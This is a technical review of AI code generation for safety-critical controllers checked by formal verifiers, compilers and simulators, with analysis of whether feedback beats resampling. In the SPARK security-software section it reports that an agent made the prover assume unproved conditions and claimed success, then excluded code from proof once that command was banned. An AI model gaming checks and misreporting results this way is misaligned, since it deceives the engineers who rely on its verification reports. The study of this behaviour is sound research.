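| Chemical detector | 0 of 10 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Total | 0 of 30 | 15 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

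The single drafts failed at different stages. All ten drafts for the ground robot compiled and passed FDR4 but failed in both Dafny and Isabelle. Nine of the ten for the underwater governor compiled, and Dafny was the first check that most of those failed. None of the ten for the chemical detector compiled.

With verifier feedback, Claude converged on the second draft in 12 of the 15 runs and on the third in the other three. The median was two drafts for every robot, even though the chemical detector has more than three times as many requirements as the ground robot. No repair broke a check that an earlier draft had passed. Wei and colleagues note that avoiding such breaks took some care, because exposing more of the controller's state to satisfy Dafny also gives FDR4 more states to search.

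Checking took between 1.6 and 14.6 minutes per run, not counting the time Claude spent writing. Nearly all the variation came from Isabelle. When a mode had no transition that was always available, Isabelle's automatic proof method searched almost to its time limit, which added 10 to 15 minutes. Once Claude supplied the missing transition, the same proof finished in seconds. Runs in which Isabelle never failed took five minutes or less.

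Wei and colleagues recorded token use for only some runs. In those runs, Claude produced roughly 250,000 to 500,000 output tokens. Even for the longest program, that was more than 400 tokens per line of finished Java.

In the third arm, the loop stopped as soon as the code compiled, passed the coverage check and linter, and translated into all three formal models. FORGE still ran the verifiers but hid their results from Claude. At the end, Dafny rejected 11 of the 15 programs, FDR4 rejected 7 and Isabelle rejected 5. Dafny was the only verifier to reject six programs, and Isabelle was the only one to reject two, so removing either would have let FORGE accept programs that failed a check. FDR4 was never the only verifier to reject a program, so these runs give no direct evidence that it was needed. Both programs that only Isabelle rejected were chemical detectors, and some of the failures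 may have been as harmless as the empty `Final` mode.

### Whether extra drafts could explain the gap

Some of the loop's success could come from its extra attempts. Wei and colleagues did not run an arm in which Claude wrote several independent drafts, but their figures put an upper limit on how well such an arm could have done.

Let $p$ be the chance that a single draft for one of the robots passes every check. Ten drafts all fail with probability $(1-p)^{10}$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value at which this probability falls to 0.05:

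$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/10} \approx 0.26.$$

At that rate, at least one of three independent drafts would pass with probability

$$1 - (1 - 0.26)^3 \approx 0.59.$$

If each of the 15 loop runs had consisted of three fresh drafts, the chance of all 15 succeeding would be at most about $0.59^{15}$, or 0.0004.

This calculation favors the resampling explanation because it allows every run three drafts, although most needed two, and assumes the highest plausible success rate for all three robots at once. Using a 99% bound raises $p_{\max}$ to 0.37 and the final probability to about 0.013, which is still small. Fresh drafts alone are therefore a poor explanation for the loop's success, provided the single drafts came from the same process as the drafts in the loop.

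### Differences between the arms

That condition probably doesn't hold. Wei and colleagues describe a single draft as the loop's first draft taken alone, before any verifier feedback. The first drafts in all three arms should therefore fail in similar ways, but their failures differ.

This is clearest for the chemical detector, where none of the ten single drafts compiled. At least nine of the ten first drafts in the two loop arms must have compiled, because the verifiers returned results on them. If all 20 drafts had come from the same process, the chance of every success falling in the loop arms would be about 0.00006.

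The ground robot's drafts also differ. FDR4 accepted all ten single drafts but rejected seven of the ten first drafts in the loop arms. Isabelle rejected all ten single drafts but only three of the ten first drafts in the loop arms. All ten single drafts had the same fault, a clash between a clock's name and a reserved word in one of the formal languages. The clash concerns FORGE's translation and does not affect whether the robot would behave safely. Changing the translator or adding a line to the prompt would probably have removed it from all ten drafts, though other faults might have remained.

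The loop arms may have had better instructions than the single draft. Wei and colleagues mention that both loop arms shared general guidance on writing the code, which prevents some deadlocks before any feedback. They describe the single-draft prompt only as the robot's specification and FORGE's standard prompts. The loop arms also used a coding agent that followed written procedures and might have caught compilation errors as it worked.

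The argument against extra drafts holds despite this problem. Together, the loop arms contain ten first drafts for each robot, all written before Claude saw any verifier feedback, and none passed every check. Ten failures out of ten again give an upper bound of 26%, without using the single-draft arm.

One of those ten drafts for the chemical detector has only a preflight failure on record, apparently from the linter, which suggests that all three verifiers accepted it before Claude had any feedback. The draft may count as a success under Wei and colleagues' criterion for single drafts, which includes only the verifiers and the audit. Counting it raises the upper bound for the chemical detector to 39% and the chance of 15 successes from fresh drafts to about 0.0015. It also means that the verifiers may not have been necessary in every run, as the totals in the table imply.

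The comparison between the loop arms is more informative, since they used the same model and the same guidance. Wei and colleagues use it to address the worry that any kind of iteration might have worked. But the arms did not get the same number of drafts, because the arm without verifier feedback stopped as soon as the early checks passed. This happened after the first draft in five runs and after the second in the other ten. Comparing only second drafts is fairer. With verifier feedback, 12 of 15 passed every check, while none of the 10 without it did.

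Even so, when Claude wrote a second draft without verifier feedback, it was correcting a compiler error or a broken coding rule and had no reason to change the code that Dafny would later reject. A better control would have told Claude only that verification had failed, or asked it to review its own work for the same number of rounds. In Sevenhuijsen and colleagues' small experiment with VeCoGen, telling the model only that verification had failed worked as well as giving it the verifier's detailed output. FORGE's corrections include a suggested fix, so they probably help more than a notice of failure alone, but the experiment doesn't test that.

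Wei and colleagues argue that their result, if anything, understates the value of feedback, because the shared guidance had already prevented some of the deadlocks that the verifiers would have found. But if a few general instructions can prevent some failures, better instructions might prevent more, leaving fewer for the loop to catch. Many of the failures involved FORGE's own conventions, which a prompt could explain.

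### What the verified controllers had proved

The same verifiers produced the feedback and determined whether a run had succeeded. That is reasonable if the goal is a program that passes those verifiers. The results don't show that the controllers were safer, because nobody compared the programs from the three study arms in a simulator or on independent tests.

A more serious weakness is that FORGE generates Dafny's preconditions and postconditions from the Java that Claude wrote, so they mostly test whether the code is consistent with itself. If Claude had set the underwater governor's minimum distance from a fixed obstacle to 30 millimetres instead of 300, the generated contract would also contain 30, and the wrong distance would not cause a deadlock. The coverage check would find a piece of Java labelled with the right requirement and pass it. All the checks would probably accept a vehicle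 that resumes normal speed at a tenth of the correct distance from an obstacle.

Wei and colleagues acknowledge part of this. They note that the coverage check finds missing requirements but not wrongly implemented ones, and they describe FORGE's output as evidence for an engineer to review. They also say that FORGE has no proof that its translators preserve the meaning of the Java, which a certifier would need.

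Yan and colleagues had earlier checked the same governor against independent requirements by formalising several safety rules and proving them in Isabelle. One rule allows the vehicle to leave collision avoidance only by returning to operator control. Another requires the governor's recommended speed on entering normal operation to be between 0.4 and 0.6 metres per second. They proved 18 lemmas for each rule, one for the starting state and 17 for the operations. Foster and colleagues' earlier version of the requirements sets the recommended speed at 1 metre per second instead. A proof that the controller never deadlocks would succeed with either speed.

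FDR4's results are also limited because it explores states one by one, so every variable needs a small, finite range of values. Foster and colleagues explain that the governor's model has too many states to check directly because it uses real numbers for distances and speeds. Yan and colleagues tried to check it for deadlock with FDR and failed for the same reason, while the proof in Isabelle took about 20 seconds. Wei and colleagues got FDR4 to finish by restricting some variables to 0 and 1, so its result applies to a much simplified governor.

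Such simplifications can hide parts of a controller. The University of York's tools set the chemical detector's gas threshold to 0 by default, so the robot treated every reading as dangerous and stopped as soon as it could. The model met eight of its nine requirements, including all those on deadlock. Only further analysis showed that the robot could never reach the state in which it moves away from an obstacle. Setting the threshold to 1 made that state reachable and exposed another fault, a random walk that might never end.

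It is also unclear how far the results extend beyond these robots. Wei and colleagues tested one model, older than the versions of Claude that Wesselink and colleagues used, and ran the loop five times per robot. All three controllers switch between modes in response to events, and all come from the research community that developed RoboChart, the language for which Wei and colleagues tuned FORGE's translator. Wei and colleagues suggest trying other companies' models and three standard problems from outside that community: a pacemaker, a steam boiler and a mine pump. FORGE cannot yet handle controllers that combine switching with continuous motion, or specifications that involve probabilities.

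## Results on vehicle, industrial-control and aerospace code

Truck makers, car suppliers, factory-automation companies and a security firm have also tested code-generating models on software closer to their own products than the code for FORGE's three robots. Few set out to measure the effect of feedback. Most of their results are success rates for a whole system, and the size of a reported gain depends heavily on the baseline.

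### Truck software without a loop

*Towards Specification-Driven LLM-Based Generation of Embedded Automotive Software* (Patil, Ung and Nyberg, 2024) proposes spec2code, a framework in which a compiler, a verifier and other "critics" send feedback to the model. Its experiment tested only single drafts from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4-turbo, both now obsolete, without the feedback loop.

The test programs were three production modules from the truck maker Scania. One warns of low steering fluid, one turns on the brake lights, and one activates a backup system if the power steering fails. The originals have between 150 and 400 lines of C. A scheduler runs each module every 10 milliseconds. None of the modules contains a loop, so a verifier needs no loop invariants.

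Each model received the requirements in seven forms, which combined a general description, detailed requirements in English, and formal specifications for the verifier Frama-C. The general description of the brake module contains little more than the requirement that a brake request turn on the lights. The detailed version adds the conditions, such as the truck's operating state and a sufficient supply voltage.

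Of the 42 resulting programs, 7 failed to compile, and Frama-C proved every condition for 12. Ten of those 12 were for the backup steering module, the shortest of the three. No program written from the general description alone passed. In their conclusion, Patil and colleagues count only two modules as verified, although their results include at least one complete proof for each of the three.

A separate tool could not show that any of the generated programs behaved like Scania's originals. Five verified versions of the steering module fell into three groups, and the tool could not show that the groups were equivalent to each other. Patil and colleagues take this as a sign that the specification allowed several interpretations. Scania's programmers had filled the gaps in the specification with their own knowledge of the truck, which the model didn't have.

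The same three researchers later took part in a much larger test, again without a loop. In *Generating Safety-Critical Automotive C-programs using LLMs with Formal Verification*, Sevenhuijsen, Patil and colleagues (2025) tried ten models and four prompt styles on three industrial modules. Of the 800 programs for each module, the verifier accepted 540 (67.5%) for one, 59 (7.4%) for another and 46 (5.8%) for the third.

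The results therefore depend heavily on the choice of module. Testing only the easiest one would suggest that unguided generation usually works. If every draft for the hardest module had the same 5.8% chance of success, a model would need 51 independent drafts for a 95% chance of at least one success. But 5.8% is an average over all ten models, so a strong model could need far fewer drafts and a weak one might never succeed.

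Some programs also broke requirements unrelated to whether their output was correct. The most common deviations were reading or writing a signal more than once and giving variables a wider scope than they needed. Reading a shared signal twice is risky because its value can change between reads. An industrial static analyser and human reviewers checked for these problems separately from the functional proof.

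VeCoGen, the loop from Scania and KTH, used the same verifier as spec2code but was tested on programming contest problems, so its results don't show how much feedback would help on modules like the hardest one here.

### Driving functions and simulators

Many requirements on a driving function concern how the car moves among other vehicles, and these are hard to express as postconditions on one piece of code. Two groups therefore put a traffic simulator in the verifier loop, which, like any test, checks the code only in the scenarios it runs.

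In *Generating Automotive Code*, Kirchner and Knoll (2025) used Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open model that a car maker can run on its own machines, to write adaptive cruise control in C++. Each draft had to have the right structure, compile, satisfy a static analyser that includes MISRA rules, and pass unit tests. Errors went back to the model until a draft passed every check. The program then controlled a car in the CARLA simulator behind a lead vehicle that moved unpredictably.

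Over three runs, the model needed an average of 16.3 iterations to reach the simulator stage. Structure and compilation took about 2 iterations each, the static analyser 4.3 and the unit tests 8. Kirchner and Knoll advise hiding the details of failed unit tests from the model, because it might otherwise fit its code to those tests. This could partly explain why the unit tests took the most iterations, though they are also the hardest of the four checks to pass.

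In the simulator, all three programs followed the lead vehicle at roughly 10 metres and kept their braking below 5 m/s². The requirement for the gap was

$$\max(c_{\min},\ \tau_{\min} \cdot v),$$

where $c_{\min}$ is a minimum distance, $\tau_{\min}$ a minimum time gap and $v$ the car's speed. With a time gap of one second, 10 metres is enough only up to 36 km/h, so the result probably applies to slow traffic.

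Kirchner and Knoll did not test generation without feedback. First drafts probably rarely passed, since the loop took many iterations, but sixteen fresh drafts without feedback might also have produced a working program.

A study from Volvo Cars and Chalmers University of Technology, *On Simulation-Guided LLM-based Code Generation for Safe Autonomous Driving Software* (Nouri, Andersson and colleagues, 2025), allows a rough comparison. In the study, GPT-4 wrote Python controllers for adaptive cruise control, for which plenty of public code exists, and for an evasive manoeuvre that changes lanes when braking cannot prevent a collision.

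The evasive controller was tested in seven traffic scenarios. In three, another car cuts in and brakes, leaving a gap of 0.4 seconds, while a skilled human driver needs 0.75 seconds to react. In two more, a further vehicle blocks the lane the car would escape into. The last two test whether the controller changes lanes unnecessarily.

After each simulation, a script turned the numerical logs into a report in English, with details such as the time and speed of a collision and the vehicle involved. GPT-4 received the report and had one chance to correct a failed controller. The researchers restarted with a new draft 20 times for each function.

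For cruise control, 6 of 20 first drafts passed every test, as did 5 of the 14 corrections. All the drafts address the same task, so the first-draft rate of 30% is a reasonable estimate for a fresh second draft. At that rate, 14 fresh drafts would produce an average of 4.2 successes. Nouri and colleagues see the difference as an advantage of correcting failed code, but with one fewer success, the corrections would have done slightly worse than fresh drafts.

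The evasive manoeuvre was much harder, and only one first draft and one correction succeeded. Six of the 20 corrections broke the program. Three of these would not run, and three failed with errors in some scenarios. Of the other 14, only 5 passed more tests than the draft they revised. The system always keeps the better version, so a bad correction only wastes time.

Nouri and colleagues also tried five open models. Mistral produced three working cruise controllers and CodeGemma one, but none of the five produced working code for the evasive manoeuvre, and corrections never added a success. Nouri and colleagues suspect that the correction prompt, which contains the old code and the test report, was too long for these models. GPT-4 and the open models are now well behind the best available, so the success rates are out of date. Bad corrections could well still do harm with newer models, since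 the harm comes from rewriting code that partly works.

The same seven scenarios were used for both feedback and the final test, so a pass is weaker evidence than one in Kirchner and Knoll's randomised traffic. All 11 experts whom Nouri and colleagues interviewed called the tool useful, mainly for saving time and trying out ideas early in development. They still wanted people to review any code meant for a real car.

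### A rule checker that rewards extra guards

Car makers also check code against style and safety rules such as MISRA's. Zinovyeva, Taleb and colleagues (2026), in *Generation and Verification*, studied this kind of check at the automotive supplier AUMOVIO, together with Amazon. They held out 822 functions from AUMOVIO's production code, 574 in C and 248 in C++, and had models write each one from its signature, documentation and requirements. A checker then counted how often the code broke rules that AUMOVIO's engineers had selected.

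The checker is a set of text patterns. Its coding rules cover practices such as testing a pointer before using it, and its architecture rules cover the separation of software layers and interface design. The models received the same rules in their instructions but did not receive the checker's results and had no chance to revise their code. The table gives the mean number of violations per function.

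| | C coding | C architecture | C++ coding | C++ architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best generated code | 1.22 | 0.54 | 1.25 | 0.02 |
| Worst generated code | 1.80 | 1.84 | 2.88 | 0.24 |
| AUMOVIO's production code | 2.45 | 2.20 | 0.84 | 0.06 |

In C, even the worst model's code broke fewer rules than engineers' code that already runs in vehicles. Zinovyeva and colleagues concluded that the models had not written better code. The generated functions test every pointer and array bound, which lowers their violation count. Human programmers often leave a test out because the calling function has already made it. A pattern checker analyzes one function at a time, so it counts the missing test as a violation.

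A program verifier also checks a function's callers. Dafny checks the precondition of the robot's `Nearest` function at every call, so the function needs no test for an empty array. A pattern checker with a rule about empty arrays would penalise a C version of `Nearest` for relying on its callers, and would accept a version that repeated the test at every level. Repeated tests use memory and make the code's running time harder to predict, and both matter in a vehicle's small computers.

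The C++ coding rules gave the opposite result, with 0.84 violations per function in the production code and 1.25 in the best model's code. These rules put more weight on AUMOVIO's own conventions for structure and interfaces, which its engineers follow by habit and the models had to learn from the prompt or from training.

A loop driven by this checker would probably lower the number of C violations further by adding more guards, without making the code safer. The scores also don't measure whether the generated functions work, because Zinovyeva and colleagues didn't compile or test them. They recommend using the checker as a quick filter before the established analysis tools.

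Nine AUMOVIO developers then used the assistant for two weeks on their own projects. It had tools for generating code, editing it and verifying it against the rules. The developers could run the verification themselves even if the AI agent did not, because the model that wrote the code should not be relied on to decide whether it needs checking. Safety standards have long called for independent checks for much the same reason.

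When asked which tool they used most, the developers chose verification in 4 of 10 selections and each of the other tools in 3. The lead is only one vote, and the survey had no usage logs. A more useful finding is that developers also ran the check on human-written code. Only one of the nine reported that the assistant's output always followed the rules, so the developers did not trust it much despite its good scores.

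### Industrial controllers

A programmable logic controller (PLC) is a rugged computer that runs machinery in factories, power stations and pipelines. Many times a second, it reads its sensors, runs its program and sets its outputs. Engineers often write these programs in Structured Text, which is much rarer than C or Java in language models' training data.

In *LLM4PLC*, Fakih, Dharmaji and colleagues (2024) describe an early verifier loop for industrial-control programs, built at the University of California, Irvine, with Siemens. A language model drafts a design and then writes the code. A grammar checker or compiler looks for syntax errors, and the model checker nuXmv looks for violations of the specification. The loop returns any errors to the language model, and an engineer can also give advice.

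Fakih and colleagues added a feedback loop, improved the prompts and fine-tuned some of the models on Structured Text. The share of successful programs rose from 47% to 72%, and experts' average rating of the code rose from 2.25 to 7.75 out of 10. Because they made these changes together, the 25-point gain in successful programs cannot be credited to the loop alone.

Later systems removed the engineer from the loop. Agents4PLC splits the work between several AI agents and checks the code with a formal verifier. With GPT-4o, it reached a verifiable rate of 68% on 16 easy tasks and 42.3% on 7 medium ones, according to *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion* (2026). *AutoPLC* (2024) describes a system built around manufacturers' different dialects of Structured Text. It finds similar past programs and repairs compiler errors. Over 90% of its programs compiled, compared with 27% of those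 Claude 3.5 wrote on its own in Siemens's dialect and 58% in the CODESYS dialect. On the 23 Agents4PLC tasks, 78% of AutoPLC's programs passed formal verification.

In *SemaPLC*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) reran all three systems with newer models, alongside a system of their own. The researchers are mostly from the appliance maker Midea and the robot maker KUKA. They used 117 tasks based on the Agents4PLC benchmark, but first had to revise 53 of them to fix faults such as wrong constants, contradictions and properties that were always true. These faults could have caused correct programs to fail or incorrect ones to pass.

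The evaluation of SemaPLC used a model checker that its agents could not access while they worked. A program passed if the model checker proved at least 80% of its properties, so a passing program could still violate up to one property in five.

| System | Feedback to the model | Mean pass rate, seven models | Pass rate with GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemaPLC's agent without tools or written guidance | None | 55.3% | 71.8% |
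| LLM4PLC | Compiler and model checker | 30.2% | 44.4% |
| AutoPLC | Compiler | 62.4% | 79.5% |
| Agents4PLC | Model checker | 63.9% | 78.6% |
| SemaPLC | Compiler and test runs | 72.6% | 82.1% |

LLM4PLC did worse than the agent with no feedback for six of the seven models, even though it has a verifier in its loop. The harm from a badly matched pipeline can evidently outweigh the benefit of its feedback. SemaPLC also beat Agents4PLC, whose loop uses the same kind of model checker as the judge. With GPT-5.5, SemaPLC solved 96 tasks and the bare agent solved 84. The written guidance on PLC programming may account for some of the 12-task difference, because the bare agent had neither the guidance nor the tools.

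Tu and colleagues came closer to separating the effects of the individual checks in a second test, which had 65 tasks that required adding a missing part to an existing plant program. They ran each finished program next to a hidden reference version and scored how often the outputs agreed. Using DeepSeek-V4-Flash, they added SemaPLC's checks one at a time.

| Checks in use | Programs that compile | Agreement with reference | Tokens per task |
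|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.6% | 23.1 | 34,000 |
| Model reviews its code with a checklist | 70.8% | 30.3 | 60,000 |
| Compiler added | 83.1% | 43.7 | 74,000 |
| Test runs added | 84.6% | 54.1 | 129,000 |

A program that doesn't compile scores zero, so part of the compiler's contribution is getting programs to run at all. Adding test runs, the last step, barely changed how many programs compiled but raised agreement by more than 10 points, so the model must have been correcting behaviour. By then the model was using nearly four times as many tokens as at the start. Tu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare the configurations on equal budgets, and they added the checks in only one order.

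In one example from a coking refinery, a controller must output 500 when the flow is low and 2500 when the flow transmitter fails, and the fault takes priority if both happen. The programs from LLM4PLC and AutoPLC didn't compile. Agents4PLC's program compiled, but a later line overwrote the fault value whenever the flow was also low. SemaPLC's first version also compiled, but it output 2500 in both cases. A test run with a forced low flow exposed the wrong value, and the model changed the line that selects it.

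The model writes its own test scenarios from the requirement, so it had to derive the right answer, 500, itself. If it had misread the requirement, the code and the test could have contained the same mistake.

The study also scores programs by searching their text for required names, calls and constants without running them, much as AUMOVIO's pattern checker does. Among the three older systems, LLM4PLC had the highest text score and the lowest agreement with the reference. With GPT-5.5, SemaPLC had the lowest text score of the four systems and the highest agreement. On this evidence, text patterns are a poor guide to what a controller does when it runs.

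Even the full version of SemaPLC left important faults. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 24.4% of the output checks found a wrong value, and most of those errors occurred when a sensor reading went beyond its limits, which is when a safety function has to work. The score also leaves out alarm and fault outputs.

The judge reached no verdict on any of the 174 properties of 32 programs with timers, mainly because the verification tools could not handle the code. For these programs, the researchers could rely only on test runs. Requirements with deadlines, such as opening the pressure valve within two seconds, usually need a timer.

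*PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) has since introduced a benchmark of 100 tasks in which a generated program controls a simulated plant that responds to each command and returns new sensor readings. The benchmark scores whether the program completed the task separately from whether it did anything unsafe along the way. A conveyor controller could deliver every part and still fail on safety by moving while a guard is open. The benchmark also counts the failures and safety violations in programs that had passed a basic check of their format and connections.

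### Aerospace requirements, small proofs and security software

In the aerospace study, *Supporting Formal Software Verification with Large Language Models* (Wang, Farrell and colleagues, 2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the properties to check. It turned English requirements into assertions, which are statements that must be true at a given point in a program. The requirements came from nine Lockheed Martin systems in which software controls physical equipment. ESBMC, the bounded model checker from the early repair loops, then tested the assertions.

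The method, SpecVerify, reached 46.5% verification accuracy. NASA's CoCoSim tool had a similar rate but raised more false alarms, some caused by errors in how it connected models and approximated numbers. Wang and colleagues also found that language models sometimes misread requirements, and concluded that people must oversee the process. These findings don't directly cover generated control code, but they are relevant to any loop that leaves the specification to a model, because a misread requirement would lead the loop to repair code to meet the wrong specification.

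Researchers at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology avoided that risk by giving models finished specifications for very small pieces of code. Their method, correctness-by-construction, starts from a specification and splits it in stages, with a proof at each one. In the robot's `Nearest` function, a person would supply the loop and its invariant, and the model would fill in a single line, such as `m := d[k]`, from an exact description of the state before and after it.

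In *LLM-based Program Synthesis in Correctness-by-Construction Engineering*, Kodetzki, Grimm and colleagues tested four models from 2026 on 57 correctness-by-construction steps from basic algorithms, a list of integers and a bank-account program. The models attempted each step ten times, starting fresh each time and without feedback. KeY, a deductive verifier for Java, checked the results.

| | Verified attempts |
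|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 450 of 570 (78.9%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 410 of 570 (71.9%) |
| Grok 4.3 | 393 of 570 (68.9%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 384 of 570 (67.4%) |
| Earlier method without a language model | 6 of 57 (10.5%) |

The earlier method is a weak baseline because it can write only simple assignments and cannot call other functions or change arrays. Of the models' 643 failures, 261 were empty answers, 133 referred to objects incorrectly, and 87 were correct recursive calls that KeY could not prove. In the remaining 162, about a quarter of the total, the model wrote the wrong code. A clearer prompt might fix many of the incorrect references, and Kodetzki and colleagues suggest adding rules for them.

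Repeating the attempt rarely helped. Claude solved 37 of the 57 steps on all ten attempts, 12 on some and 8 on none, so ten attempts raised the share of solved steps only from 79% to 86%. The 8 unsolved steps would need a change such as a better prompt or a verifier that can handle the code. Kodetzki and colleagues did not test whether KeY's error messages would have helped.

*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes how AI agents at the German company secunet wrote a large collection of security software in SPARK, the verifiable subset of Ada. The agents, which ran first on GPT-5.5 and later on Claude Opus 4.8, wrote encryption routines, secure network protocols and a messaging client. SPARK's verifier, GNATprove, returned every unproved condition to the agent, which classified it as a bug, a missing contract, a weak invariant or a limit of the prover before attempting a repair.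 The agents also received feedback from standard test vectors and trial connections to other companies' software.

GNATprove eventually proved all 49,280 conditions in about 78,000 lines of code. One component, a hash map with 5,039 of those conditions, was human-written. A human supervisor gave general directions and reviewed the results but wrote none of the agents' code or proofs. Philipp estimates that one encryption scheme took six hours of supervision and would have taken a junior SPARK developer about six weeks. He presents this single comparison only as an illustration.

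The conditions vary greatly in strength. For some encryption routines, including AES, GNATprove showed that the code computes the right function. For the post-quantum schemes and the network protocols, it mostly showed only the absence of run-time errors such as overflows and reads outside an array. In the secure-shell component, every proof succeeded even though the agent had swapped two fields in the formula for session keys. The error was discovered when the program failed to exchange encrypted messages with OpenSSH, a widely used implementation.

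The agent also cheated by inserting a command that makes GNATprove assume conditions the agent couldn't prove, and then reporting success. A person noticed this, but after Philipp banned the command, the agent began to exclude parts of the code from proof. Banning such exclusions automatically wasn't practical, because some code, such as the network connections, has to stay outside the proof.

Philipp didn't test the agents without feedback, so the collection shows what they can finish with a verifier, some tests and a supervisor, but not how many of the proofs depended on the loop. In November 2026, AdaCore's *AI Code Generation for Safety-Critical Software* announced a product that uses this approach, GNAT Foundry, which combines AI generation with SPARK proofs and links from code to requirements.

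### Which comparisons isolate feedback

None of these studies isolated the effect of feedback, which requires giving two groups the same model, instructions and number of drafts, and showing the checker's findings to only one of them. FORGE came closer by hiding the verifiers' results from one of its loops, but that loop also stopped earlier.

| Study | Code | Judge | Did the judge's or other checkers' results go back to the model? | Comparison | Isolates feedback? |
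|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patil and colleagues | Three truck modules in C | Frama-C | No | Two models, seven forms of specification | No |
| Sevenhuijsen and colleagues | Three vehicle modules in C | Formal verifier, static analyser, people | No | Ten models, four prompt styles | No |
| Kirchner and Knoll | Cruise control in C++ | Static checks, unit tests, simulator | Yes | None | No |
| Nouri and colleagues | Two driving functions in Python | Simulator | Yes, once per draft | First drafts and corrections | Partly; small numbers |
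| Zinovyeva and colleagues | 822 vehicle functions in C and C++ | Pattern checker | No | Five model versions and production code | No |
| Fakih and colleagues | PLC programs | Compiler, model checker, experts | Yes | Models without the pipeline | No; prompts and training also changed |
| *AutoPLC* | PLC programs | Compiler, formal verifier | Yes, from the compiler | General models and earlier systems | No; retrieved examples also added |
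| Tu and colleagues | PLC programs | Model checker, hidden reference runs | Yes, from other checks | Bare agent, three systems, checks added in turn | Partly; unequal budgets |
| Wang and colleagues | Assertions for nine aerospace systems | ESBMC | No test of code repair | CoCoSim and other models | No |
| Kodetzki and colleagues | 57 small steps in Java | KeY | No | Four models and an older method | No |
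| Philipp | Security software in SPARK | GNATprove, tests, people | Yes | Estimated manual effort | No |

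## Whether feedback does better than drawing more samples

A verifier loop gives a model both feedback and extra attempts, so comparing it with a single draft mixes the two effects.

In *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, Verma (2026) found that a small code model solved more short Python tasks when retries simply repeated the original task than when each retry showed it its failed program and the test results. The model solved 56.6% of the tasks at the first attempt. With up to eight retries, it solved 68.8% with feedback and 74.9% without. Comparing the feedback result only with the first attempt would make feedback appear to add 12.2 points.

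### The arithmetic of drafts and repairs

The estimate for FORGE used the formula for independent drafts: if each passes with probability $p$, at least one of $n$ passes with probability $1-(1-p)^n$. A repair chain needs a separate probability for each draft, because each revision starts from a different failure. Let $q_1$ be the chance that the first draft passes, and $q_i$ the chance that draft $i$ passes after all the earlier ones have failed. The chain fails only if every draft fails, so it succeeds within $n$ drafts with probability

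$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-q_i).$$

Both methods start with an ordinary draft, so $q_1=p$. Repair pulls ahead if the later drafts pass more often than fresh ones would.

The table compares fresh drafts with two repair chains on a hypothetical task where a fresh draft passes 5% of the time. In the steady chain, every repair has a 20% chance of success. In the fading chain, the chance starts at 20% and halves with each later repair.

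| Drafts written | Fresh drafts | Steady repair chain | Fading repair chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 10% | 24% | 24% |
| 4 | 19% | 51% | 35% |
| 10 | 40% | 87% | 38% |

The fading chain does better at first, but fresh drafts overtake it at the tenth draft. More rounds would hardly help, because the chain levels off at about 38%, while twenty fresh drafts would reach 64%. If repairs fade like this, combining the two methods works better than using either alone. Five fresh drafts with one repair each also make ten drafts in total, and this combination succeeds 75% of the time.

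Repair can help most on tasks where $p$ is close to zero. For example, a proof might need 12 loop invariants, each of which the model gets right half the time. A fresh draft passes only if all 12 are right, which happens once in 4,096 drafts, so ten drafts have about a 0.2% chance of producing a correct proof. If the verifier identifies the wrong invariants, the model can keep the right ones and guess again only at the rest. It then needs five drafts on average and has a 99% chance of finishing within ten, even though it is no better at guessing.

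Real verifiers rarely give exact feedback, as the brief error messages from Dafny and Verus show. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example with exact feedback, in which an agent repairs small Boolean programs by trying candidates in a fixed order. The agent needed 1,094 verifier calls on average when it sent every candidate to the verifier, and 10.42 when it kept each counterexample and skipped the candidates that the counterexample ruled out. Both versions end with the same program, but the faster one still has to examine the skipped candidates itself, so computing time falls by a smaller factor than the number of calls. The feedback made the search faster but didn't let the agent find any program it couldn't have found without it. A language model can gain more, because a counterexample may lead it to write a program that it would almost never have written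 otherwise.

### The 4/δ bound and its assumptions

*The 4/δ Bound* (Dantas, Cordeiro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a formula for how long a verifier loop will take. It divides the work into four stages: writing the code, compiling it, finding the loop invariants, and getting the solver to prove the result. On each try, the program either clears its current stage, with probability $\delta$, or stays there for another try, and it never moves back to an earlier stage.

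The average follows in two steps. Let $E$ be the average number of tries needed to clear one stage. The first try always happens, and with probability $1-\delta$ it leaves the program where it started, so

$$E = 1 + (1-\delta)E, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad E = \frac{1}{\delta}.$$

If each try at a stage succeeds with probability $\delta$, four stages in a row take $4/\delta$ tries on average. If some stages are easier and $\delta$ is only the lowest rate, $4/\delta$ is an upper limit on the average. A success rate of 0.3 gives about 13 tries, 0.5 gives 8, and 0.8 gives 5.

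Dantas and colleagues also give $4/\delta - 3$ as an exact average, which is inconsistent with their theorem. That figure would be right for the number of drafts, because one draft can clear several stages and only a failure requires another. The average number of drafts is therefore $1 + 4(1/\delta - 1) = 4/\delta - 3$.

An engineer setting a time limit also needs to know how common slow runs are. According to Dantas and colleagues, the chance that a run is unfinished after $k$ tries is at most a constant times $(1-\delta)^k$. This is too optimistic. A run is unfinished if fewer than four of its $k$ tries succeeded, so the exact chance is

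$$\sum_{i=0}^{3}\binom{k}{i}\,\delta^i(1-\delta)^{k-i}.$$

With $\delta = 0.5$ and 16 tries, which is twice the average, the exact chance is 1.1%. The constant in the proof would give about 0.01%.

The paper reports 90,000 simulated trials, all of which finished, with averages very close to $4/\delta$. The simulation used no language model or verifier. It drew the time spent in each stage from the probability distribution that the theorem assumes, so the match confirms the arithmetic but is not evidence about real loops.

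Real loops are unlikely to have a constant $\delta$ because tasks differ in difficulty, and hard tasks add more tries than easy ones save. If half the tasks have a $\delta$ of 0.9 and half have 0.1, the average $\delta$ of 0.5 suggests 8 tries, but the true average is 22. If the model can never solve a task, $\delta$ is 0 and the theorem gives no guarantee.

The success rate can also fall during a single run. *The Debugging Decay Index* (2025) describes repairs whose effectiveness decays roughly exponentially with the number of attempts. The fading chain in the table above behaves this way, and about 62% of such runs would never finish. Because $\delta$ can drift, Dantas and colleagues suggest monitoring it and clearing the model's context when it drops too low. *The Debugging Decay Index* similarly proposes a fresh start at a calculated point within a fixed budget of six attempts.

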